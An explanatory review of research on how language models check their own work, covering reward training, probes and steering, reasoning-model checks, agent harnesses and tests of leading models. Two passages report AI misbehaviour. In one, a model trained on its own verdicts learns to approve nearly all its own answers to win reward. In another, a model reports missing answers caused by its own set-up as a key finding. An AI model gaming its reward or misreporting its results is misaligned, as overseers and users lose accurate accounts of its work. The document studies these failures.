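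Alternating between the two kinds of reward worked best overall. It raised average accuracy to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points more than training only to solve problems. The judging also takes extra computation.

Later work supports the finding that practice in checking can improve first attempts. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning was trained to revise its answers after feedback from a verifier. Its accuracy before any feedback also rose, from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Average first-attempt accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 29.8% when the model gave itself the feedback, and 31.2% when the trained verifier gave it.

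All of this depends on what decides the reward. In the February study, an answer key scored the model's verdicts. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) tests using the model's own verdicts as the reward for its answers. Without safeguards, the model learned to approve almost everything it wrote, because that was the easiest way to earn a reward. Over 400 training steps, its score on a test of following instructions fell by about 19 points, to well below where it had started.

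## Inside the network: noticing an error and acting on it

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's text or training and observed what it wrote. Researchers can also examine the numbers that a network computes to produce each token. This helps them tell whether a network that fails to check its work contains no sign of the error or contains one that never affects the output.

A language model's network is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer adds something to the activations, the numbers that represent each token. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and other parts transform what is already there. The activations after the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token.

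Probes can show what information the activations contain, such as whether a sum is wrong. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, which shows how changing them affects the output.

### Comparing numbers before computing them

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied how four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, judge a finished solution. Each solution added two single-digit numbers and then stated the answer, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The experimenters replaced one or both of the results with another number from 10 to 19, and the model had to complete a sentence saying whether the solution was valid. They tested solutions in pairs, one with an error and one without, and counted a pair only if both verdicts were right. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

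| Error | Example | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| in the sum | 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | 60.5% |
| in the final answer | 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | 59.0% |
| the same error in both | 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | 12.4% |

Random guessing would get about a quarter of the pairs right. The model did worse than that on repeated errors because it tended to call solutions containing them valid. The other three models correctly judged 86% to 99% of the pairs with a single error, but they also had great difficulty with repeated errors. Yet all four models predicted the right result of the addition every time.

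Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated how much each connection inside the network affected the verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' behaviour almost completely. Many of these connections involved attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the sum match the digits of the final answer. The researchers call these consistency heads.

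They then had the model read a solution with a repeated error, but replaced the activations of six of these heads with those from a solution with an error only in the sum. This made the model much better at detecting the repeated error, so the heads do influence its verdict.

Comparing the two numbers can't reveal that 5 + 8 = 16 is wrong if the rest of the text agrees with it. This may partly explain why GPT-4, a much larger model, seldom recovered from a wrong result that the text had already reused.

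Recomputing the sum would reveal the error, but the network computes the result too late for the layers that compare the numbers to use it. Probes could decode the correct result only in layers above these. An attention head can use only what earlier tokens' activations contained at its own layer, so a head in the middle of the stack has no access to a result that appears near the top.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by feeding the result into a lower layer. All the sums lie between 10 and 19, so once the model has read the "1" of "16", its higher layers can already predict that the next digit should be 3. They added the layer 22 activations at the "1" to layer 1 at the "6". Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points and did not fall markedly on errors in the sum alone.

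Writing out a check should have a similar effect. If a model writes the sum again, the new result becomes part of the text, and the lower layers can compare it with the old one. A model could miss an error when it reads a line but catch it by redoing the line in writing. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test this, because their models had to give a verdict immediately. The models were also asked to judge solutions they were given, so the experiment explains why models fail to detect errors more directly than why they fail to check unprompted.

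### Right answers behind wrong outputs

A model's activations can contain information about the right answer even when it writes a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to add three-digit numbers and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. They trained probes to predict the hundreds digit, where most of its errors occurred.

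In the last few layers, the best probes predicted the digit the model was about to write roughly 92% of the time. Other probes predicted the correct digit more than 90% of the time, although the experimenters had chosen the sums so that the model got half of them wrong. Even if all of these probes' mistakes were on sums the model got wrong, the probes would still have found the right digit for roughly 80% of them.

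A probe might do this by adding the two numbers itself, since the activations also contain them. Sun and colleagues therefore looked at layer 5, where probes could read the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy but couldn't yet predict the sum. This suggests that the probes weren't simply adding the numbers. The test isn't conclusive, because deeper layers may hold the numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the activations probably contain partial, noisy information about the right result.

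They also trained probes to predict whether the model's digit would be wrong. Most of these probes were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Without further training, the same probes were about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems that required only addition.

Sun and colleagues then used a detector to trigger retries. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong. After each flagged step, a program added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and began the equation again. With the best wording, the model fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. With a sterner remark, it fixed 9.0% and made one correct step wrong.

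Detection was good, but the chance that a retry repaired an error (r in the earlier calculations) was only about 0.12. The model must have been prone to repeat most of these errors, at least with the wrong line still in its context. Unprompted checking would therefore have helped little, even if the model had used the information in its activations to decide when to check.

### Information a model contains but may not use

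A probe that predicts errors shows that the activations differ between right and wrong steps, but not that the model uses the difference. Suppose a layer's activations consisted of only two numbers, u and v, and the next token depended only on u. If v were high whenever the model was about to make a mistake, a probe could be trained to predict every mistake from v, even though changing v would have no effect on what the model wrote.

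To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Bertolazzi and colleagues did this with the consistency heads. Attempts to improve whole solutions in this way have been less successful.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell right from wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong solution, their probe for Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong one the higher error score 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures for four other models were between 72% and 85%. Stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

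After the first step, the probe could already separate the two groups 79% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that saw only the text. Yuan and colleagues call this "hidden error awareness". But many solutions probably contain no error at that point, so the probe may be predicting a later error rather than detecting one already made. Its success could also come partly from detecting hard problems, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because in three of four models the probe scored wrong solutions clearly higher than right ones to the same problem. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-14B, the average scores were close, at 0.50 and 0.45.

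Yuan and colleagues then tried to use this signal to improve the models' answers:

- Steering away from the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, while a majority vote gave 75%.
- Retrying every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points. Retrying only those that the model had really got wrong raised it by 1 point.
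- Replacing activations in a wrong solution with those from a right one made the results worse, and in one setting reduced accuracy to zero.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The experiments don't fully establish this, because activations from another solution may disrupt a network whether or not it uses the signal. The retry with perfect error detection mainly shows that the models were bad at repairing their mistakes, as they were in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

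Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched more systematically in a network with only 3 million parameters. They trained it on Countdown puzzles whose solutions contained explicit BACK steps, each returning to an earlier position. Towards the end of a solution, probes could separate successes from failures about 94% of the time. Steering along the directions they found, at many positions and strengths, changed how long the solutions were and how often the network went back, but never consistently improved the answers. In one of the better settings, it corrected 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 4.

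In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong results in the earlier turns of multi-step calculations and tested four small models, one of them in two modes. Probes distinguished conversations with and without errors more than 98% of the time, but did no better than chance at predicting which errors would lead to a wrong final answer. Without a thinking mode, the models never expressed doubt in their replies.

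Most of the probes' success came from the first layer. One layer is unlikely to be enough to redo a calculation, so the probes may have responded mainly to numbers that looked out of place. The test of whether the probes could predict wrong answers is also weak. Even without a planted error, the models in their non-thinking modes solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, and planted errors reduced this by 4 to 8 percentage points. There were therefore few cases in which an error turned a right answer into a wrong one.

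A probe can also have high average accuracy but do poorly on the mistakes themselves. The readiness probe on iGSM problems, for example, missed many of the model's actual premature steps. The probing studies provide good evidence that activations often contain signs of an error, but much less evidence that a model could correct the error by responding to them.

### What triggers backtracking

An internal sign of an error can lead a model to correct itself only if the sign makes it more likely to write the words that begin a correction. Researchers have looked for this connection by steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes an earlier study that made models correct themselves more often by adding a "backtracking" direction to their activations.

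In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated where such a direction comes from. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had tuned on R1's outputs. They collected 300 reasoning texts from the tuned model and marked where it backtracked. They averaged its activations 8 to 13 tokens before those points, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted its average activations across the texts. This gave them a direction associated with upcoming backtracking. They then calculated a direction in the same way from the base model's activations on the same texts.

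Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, and worked about as well as the tuned model's own direction. Neither direction had this effect on the base model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated). The base model therefore already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, but only the tuned model backtracks in response to it.

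It is unclear what the base model's direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of the word "wait", so Ward and colleagues suspect that it stands for a more abstract concept. The direction is also present in much of the text that isn't followed by backtracking, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it, so it is probably one of several triggers. Even random noise made the tuned model write "wait" somewhat more often.

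The study covers only one pair of models, and it counts words rather than successful corrections. The base model produced these activations while processing another model's reasoning, which was full of hesitation, so it might not produce them when it makes an arithmetic mistake in its own writing.

The abstract concept could plausibly be low confidence. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) examined three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models at points where the models had reached an answer and could have stopped. They had each model rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 9, then calculated the direction that separated high ratings from low ones.

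They then steered the models without asking for a rating. Subtracting the confidence direction raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points. A direction calculated from the difference between going back and stopping could change how often the models went back, but had little effect on their stated confidence.

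Most of the backtracking in these models corrected nothing. In about 87% of cases, a model proposed only one distinct answer, though it usually reached that answer several times. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the confidence direction after a mid-reasoning answer, the remaining text became about 1,300 tokens shorter on average, with little loss of accuracy.

Adding it from the beginning did more harm on hard problems. For example, Olmo 3's accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, probably because the model needed to backtrack at some of the early steps.

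These results suggest that whether a model checks its work depends on how confident it is, regardless of whether it has made an error. If so, it would check right answers unnecessarily and miss confident mistakes. However, as Cheng and colleagues point out, steering shows only that the direction can affect backtracking, not that the model normally relies on it. In one of the three models, the signal's natural strength didn't predict whether the model would stop.

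Non-reasoning models sometimes correct themselves unprompted too. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analyses 146 cases in which Llama-3.3-70B went off topic and then returned to the question with phrases such as "Wait, that's not right". Some internal features associated with self-correction were active throughout the off-topic passage, before the model wrote anything about a mistake. Features associated with backtracking became more active as the correction approached and peaked just after it began.

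The experimenters found the backtracking features by searching for terms such as "apologize" and "mistake", so part of the peak may just reflect the words of the correction. The analysis also covers only successful corrections, so it can't show whether the same early signs appear when the model never returns to the topic. Leaving the topic may be easier to detect than a wrong sum.

### Learning when to use a skill

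If base models already contain some of the parts needed for checking, reasoning training may mainly teach them when to use those parts. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea for reasoning in general by building hybrids of base and reasoning models.

They first had a program sort the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 groups by their activations, to find basic operations of reasoning such as verifying an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. For each group, they then trained a direction that pushed the base model towards that kind of sentence. In the hybrid, the base model wrote the text while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two would have continued differently, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add to the base model.

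Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap in accuracy between the two models the hybrid closed:

```
recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)
```

Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, recovery was about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for four that DeepSeek had tuned on R1's outputs. The fairest comparison is between models that started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. These are the results on GSM8K:

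| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | tuning on R1's outputs | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | tuning, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

Both the trained directions and the choice between them mattered. Replacing the directions with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model, and choosing the kind of sentence at random reduced recovery from about 77% to 20–28% in the two pairs tested. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while tuning on another model's reasoning also teaches new ones.

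This agrees with the finding that reinforcement learning seldom introduces the word "wait" but often makes it more common. Studies of network structure also offer support. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that found that tuning and distillation create many new attention heads for reasoning, while reinforcement learning with GRPO activates far fewer.

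For unprompted checking, though, most of the problem may be learning when to check. To check at the right moment, a model needs some sign that a step might be wrong, and in the hybrid, the reasoning model supplied that sign. Venhoff and colleagues steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning, but the reasoning model helped select all of them. The recovery scores also cover reasoning as a whole, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from checking.

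The choice of base models also matters. All four models trained by reinforcement learning started from the Qwen2.5 family, and other researchers had found Qwen2.5 models checking their work before any such training. The hybrid for Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-tuned version recovered almost nothing and was slightly worse than the base model on two of the three tests. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding, from the same pair of models, that a backtracking direction doesn't make base Llama backtrack.

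In that pair, the base model contains a related signal, but neither study could produce the behaviour by steering, so "base models know how to reason" is too strong a claim there. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that better steering directions might achieve more, so low recovery doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill.

### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, from July 2026, tries to explain why models correct a user's errors but not the same errors in their own responses. It treats a model's own error as a disturbance in the model's internal state and examines whether the disturbance grows or fades as the model keeps writing.

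Let h_t be the internal state at step t. The derivative J_t describes how a small change in the previous state affects this one. Multiplying these derivatives over T steps gives an operator F that describes how the change develops over the whole passage:

```
J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_(t−1)
F = J_1 × J_2 × ... × J_T
```

According to the theory, a model has the blind spot exactly when the spectral radius of F, written ρ, is at least 1. The spectral radius is the size of F's largest eigenvalue. It is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks at each step, in the long run, when F is applied repeatedly. In the simplest case, where the state is a single number and each step multiplies a disturbance by 0.9, about 35% of it remains after ten steps. If the factor is 1.1, the disturbance grows to about 2.6 times its original size.

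The proof assumes that the derivatives are bounded, that the largest eigenvalue is unique, and that each step's state equals the previous step's state plus an update. The last assumption is wrong for transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models. In a transformer, each layer adds to the output of the layer below it for the same token. The next token starts from its own list of numbers and receives information about earlier tokens through attention.

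The theory also doesn't match the experiment it is meant to explain. It treats the model's own error as an internal disturbance and the user's error as a token in the text. In Tsui's benchmark, both errors are text that someone else wrote, and only their place in the conversation differs. The theory doesn't explain why moving the same words from one turn to another should change ρ, or why a disturbance that fades should be easier to detect when the wrong number remains in the text either way.

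The paper also proposes a condition for when a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction. If κ measures the relative size of the disturbance that the word causes, κ must exceed a threshold:

```
κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)
```

But the proof derives the opposite inequality, that κ must be below the threshold for ρ to stay under 1. The threshold is also useless when ρ is at least 1, the case where it is needed, because it is then zero or negative. The paper calls it "vacuous" there. The paper tests "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where κ is about 0.243 and the threshold is about 0.026. At that value of ρ, the theory predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to remove.

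The measurements look more favourable:

| Model | Estimated ρ | Measured blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.31 | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.22 | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.81 | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 7.4% |

The first two are non-reasoning models and the last two are reasoning models. Any difference between the two types, such as the number of corrections in their tuning data, would fit these figures just as well. The paper reports that its predictions match the measured rates to within 3.2%, but that figure describes how closely a line matches the measurements it was fitted to. The theory predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not its size.

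The main comparison is also inconsistent. It gives the four models an average blind spot of 64.5% without any correction method, but that is Tsui's average for 14 models. The four figures above average about 36%.

The evidence is therefore correlational and doesn't show that ρ causes the blind spot. To test that, researchers would have to change ρ in a single model without altering its training or the text, and see whether the model corrected more errors. Tsui intervened in this way on the conversational-role direction, which led models to correct more of the errors in their own turn.

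## Checking by reasoning models and agents in use

Reasoning models check their work constantly, but the checks may not improve their answers. A check can lead a model to correct a wrong answer, confirm its current answer, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. To count these outcomes, researchers have to mark every point in the model's reasoning where it reached an answer.

### Checks after the first answer

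*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics collections, and another language model marked each line that gave a possible final answer. People who reviewed 100 of the solutions agreed with 94% of the marks.

When models kept reasoning after reaching an answer, their next answer matched the previous one more than 90% of the time. For most models, fewer than 2% of the checks replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The reasoning after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

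These figures make the checks look almost useless, but most checks follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. It is more informative to ask what share of the errors they removed. Kang and colleagues also had a program stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer, which allows a rough estimate:

| Problems | Wrong answers if stopped early | Wrong answers with full reasoning | Share of errors removed | Tokens saved by stopping |
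|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 (easiest) | 5.6% | 2.6% | 54% | 49% |
| AMC | 10.0% | 7.0% | 30% | 37% |
| AIME 2024 | 22.1% | 17.9% | 19% | 29% |
| Olympiad Bench | 23.1% | 19.8% | 14% | 28% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 29.2% | 17% | 23% |

On the easiest problems, the later reasoning removed about half the errors. The program may sometimes have mistaken an intermediate result for an answer and stopped too soon, so the benefit of checking may be smaller than the table shows.

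The corrections took many tokens. Averaged over the five collections, Qwen3-8B used about 13,000 tokens per right answer when the program stopped it early. Each additional right answer from the later reasoning took about 119,000 tokens.

Training seems to improve a model's first answers much more than its later corrections. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller model's first answers became 7.7 percentage points more accurate, while the contribution of later reasoning to accuracy grew by only 0.1 points. For the larger model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

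They also tuned two non-reasoning models on long solutions, varying the share that contained a real correction from 0% to 100%. After a wrong answer, the chance that the model's next answer was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no clear trend. Tuning on solutions that returned to the answer more often did raise accuracy, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. This supports what the iGSM experiments suggested, that text with corrections partly teaches models to avoid mistakes.

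### Checks along the way

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its first answer, so counting only from that answer onward misses any mistakes the model caught earlier. In *ReasoningFlow*, which covers competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics, reasoning models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per solution and final answers about 6 times. These counts are approximate because language models labelled most of the solutions.

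The earlier checks seem to be more useful. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the corrected version contributed to a right final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the original version. But nearly two thirds of the corrected steps were originally sound, so many of the corrections may have been prompted by false alarms. A sound step can still build on an earlier mistake, though.

Most uncorrected errors did not make the final answer wrong. Of all the wrong steps in the reasoning models' solutions, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. An error in a chain of arithmetic is much more likely to affect the answer, because each step supplies the number for the next.

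### Does checking follow the chance of error?

Kang and colleagues found that, on easier problems, the models they tested reached an answer early and then returned to it more often than they did on hard problems. This looks like the opposite of what an efficient model would do, which is to check most where it is most likely to be wrong.

Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer saved about half of the tokens on Math500 and less than a quarter on the harder AIME 2025. But the model still wrote more after its first answer on AIME 2025, about 5,300 tokens per problem compared with 2,800 on Math500. That is only about twice as many, although its first answers were wrong six times as often on AIME 2025.

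Checking took about 95,000 tokens for each additional right answer on the easier Math500 and 92,000 on the harder AIME 2025. By this measure, it was about as efficient on easy problems as on hard ones. Most checks on an easy problem are still redundant, and a user who needs a quick answer to a simple sum has to wait for all of them.

Other work suggests that models adjust their effort poorly when they make mistakes. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote about as much after a wrong first step as after one that was enough to reach the right answer. When the first step was wrong, the final answer usually was too. But hard problems make both errors more likely, so the wrong first step may not have caused the wrong answer.

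In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), a model answered each question immediately, then again with full reasoning. It often reached the same wrong answer both times. In those cases, the longer solution was no more an independent check than redoing a calculation with the same mistake.

The doubts that models express are linked to errors, but only loosely. In *ReasoningFlow*, 78.1% of the steps that reasoning models commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66.2% of those about which they expressed uncertainty and 45.6% of those about which they expressed doubt or disagreement. OLMo-3 also wrote "wait" more often after a planted error than after correct steps.

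### Agents, tools and code

An agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model writes a command, called a tool call, and a surrounding program, often called a harness, runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then decides what to do next. The tool results can expose mistakes that the model would miss if it only reread its own reasoning.

For arithmetic, the obvious tool is code. An agent could solve the five-step chain from the introduction by running this:

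```
a = 7
b = a + 5
c = 3 * b
d = c - 8
e = 2 * d
print(e)
```

The computer prints 56, with no risk of 3 × 12 becoming 34. Code removes most of the need to check the arithmetic, but unless the model's instructions require code, it may not run any, just as it may not check its work. The model must also translate the problem into code correctly and copy the result accurately. In the long additions described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made mistakes in these steps.

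### Repeating a call that has just failed

When a tool call fails, the environment has already detected the error, and the model only has to try something else. In August 2026, Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether small models do. The experiment covered six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in simulated tool use and in the repair of short programs. Each test item contained a fixed wrong call, such as one with a missing argument or a misspelt tool name. Gumaan compared the model's probability of writing that call before and after the text recorded its failure:

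```
corrective gain = log P(failed call, before the failure)
                  − log P(failed call, after the failure)
```

A positive gain means the record of the failure makes a repeat less likely. The gain was negative on average for every model in both settings, and negative for at least 90% of individual items. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. When the models always wrote their most probable next token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

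The models might have misunderstood the error message or copied the call because it was now in the text. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. The call's presence alone accounted for 83% of the effect. This strongly supports the context explanation in very small models and suggests that clearer error messages would not solve the problem.

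Gumaan then compared several ways of handling the failure:

| What the harness does | Result |
|---|---|
| replaces the failed call with a description of what went wrong | removes 76% of the effect; exact repeats fall to zero |
| blocks the failed call when the model chooses its tokens | acts on the copying directly, at no extra cost |
| adds an instruction not to repeat the call | no reduction in repeats |
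| deletes the failed attempt and starts again | exact repeats become 2.6 times as frequent; task success unchanged |

The instruction probably fails because the call it forbids is still in the context, where the model can copy it. Deleting the call fails because it restores the text that led the model to make the call, and a model that always picks the most probable token will then make the same call again.

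The deletion result also shows how planted errors can mislead. The models almost never wrote the planted wrong calls before seeing them, so deleting one would look like a perfect cure. But when a model chose the wrong call itself, deleting it restores the context in which the model preferred that call. A useful retry needs to include new information about the failure but leave out the failed call.

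Gumaan's models are far smaller than those behind most commercial agents. The copying effect weakened as model size increased, so its size in a leading model could be very different.

### Weak checks in terminal work

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, studied larger agents that complete computer tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They compared two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with the 744-billion-parameter frontier model GLM-5.2. GPT-5 labelled what had gone wrong in a sample of failed attempts.

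The labels distinguish missing checks from weak ones. A check is missing if the agent declares the task complete without testing its main functions, or tests only something irrelevant. It is weak if the agent tests its work but overlooks a property that the solution needs. Weak checks were among the most frequent failures for all three models, along with repeated steps and disregarded requirements, and were substantially more common in the small models than in GLM-5.2. Missing checks were not among the most frequent failures, so weak checks may be a bigger problem for these agents than missing ones. The labels cover only failed attempts and don't show how often successful agents checked just as poorly.

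The small models would have solved many more tasks by retrying if they could have recognised success. On the easier of two sets of tasks, Tmax-9B succeeded in 55.1% of single attempts but solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. To test whether models could recognise success, Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and had it score how likely each attempt was to have succeeded. A program then kept the attempt with the highest score.

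| How the attempt is chosen | Success, easier tasks | Success, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| by Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| by Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| by GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| perfectly | 85.0% | 56.2% |

In one task, only one of 32 attempts had worked, but Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 as successes. The models had instructions to judge strictly and to distrust the agent's own claims, so a lack of prompting can't explain such errors. The errors are evidence that small models, at least, lack the ability to check work reliably. However, the judges could only read the logs, while a working agent can also run tests.

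All three models were also overconfident before they began. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and GLM-5.2 by 13. If low confidence prompts a model to check, as the steering experiments on reasoning models suggest, overconfident agents will check too rarely.

### When a program forces the check

A harness can trigger checks so that the model doesn't have to decide when to make them. The harness in *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current subgoal on top. It triggers a check whenever a subgoal becomes active, an action fails or the situation changes materially. The model must then report, in a fixed format, whether the subgoal still serves the task and whether anything is blocking it.

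Depending on the verdict, the program removes a completed subgoal, adds a missing prerequisite to the stack, or returns to the goal below if the current one no longer makes sense. After two consecutive failures, it also prompts the model to diagnose the cause.

In one task, the agent had to settle a dinner bill through a payment app, but the app rejected its requests because it hadn't logged in. In the standard loop, ReAct, the model reasons, acts and reads the result with no forced checks. With ReAct, the agent kept sending unauthorised requests and guessing login details until it ran out of steps. With the Verify-Backtrack Loop, the first rejection triggered a check, the model identified the missing login, and the program made login the next subgoal. The agent then finished the task.

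The table shows success rates with ReAct and with the new loop. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, ALFWorld simulates household chores, and ScienceWorld simulates school experiments.

| Model | AppWorld, harder tasks | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% → 30.7% | 81.3% → 87.3% | 33.2% → 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% → 31.7% | 85.1% → 94.8% | 50.7% → 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% → 60.0% | 84.3% → 94.8% | 57.8% → 71.6% |

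When Liu and colleagues removed the regular checks but kept the goal stack and the diagnosis, Qwen3.5-9B still solved 28.1% of the harder AppWorld tasks, so most of its 22-point gain didn't depend on those checks. They mattered more on ALFWorld, where removing them lowered the same model's success rate to 76.1%, below its rate with ReAct.

Asking a model to reflect more often is not enough either. Liu and colleagues also tested a method that has the model reflect on its goal before each action but lets it decide how to recover. The method lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's success on the harder AppWorld tasks from 56.1% to 48.7%.

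Forced checks use more tokens, but they sometimes reduce the number of tokens used per solved task. On the harder AppWorld tasks, Qwen3.5-9B used twice as many tokens per task with the new loop, but so many more attempts succeeded that tokens per solved task fell from about 2.6 million to 1.5 million. On ScienceWorld, tokens per solved task rose from about 201,000 to 343,000.

To check its work unprompted, a model has to suspect a problem, investigate it and act on what it finds. An agent loop triggers the check and handles most of the response, so an agent that performs well in the loop may never check its work without it. Even in the loop, the model still has to judge the work, and a wrong judgement can lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

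### Leading models at research work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested leading models on tasks from its own work. In the October 2026 round (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes was failing to check a result before reporting it. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A single run with a larger budget could have revealed the problem.

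Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for employees. In the October round, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement, possibly because open-ended work is harder to check. Mathematics problems usually have a definite answer to test, but a research plan can be poor without containing any plain error.

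Observations like these don't show why a model failed to check its work. GPT-6 Astra may have been unable to recognise that the missing answers suggested a problem with its own set-up, or it may have been able to but not in the habit of looking. Its instructions may have emphasised findings over checks, or it may have had too little time or too few tokens left for another run.

The harness makes the causes still harder to separate. Suvarna and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on the same tasks in four harnesses, and its average score ranged from 25% to 43%. A user who saw only the lowest-scoring setup could easily blame the model for failures that a different harness would have prevented.

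To separate the causes, an experimenter would have to return to the same point in the task and change one condition at a time. If GPT-6 Astra spotted the flaw when the results were presented as a colleague's work, it would have had the ability to find it. If a larger budget led it to rerun the experiment unprompted, the budget limit would be the likelier cause. If only an explicit request worked, the model would have had the skill and resources but not the habit of using them unprompted.
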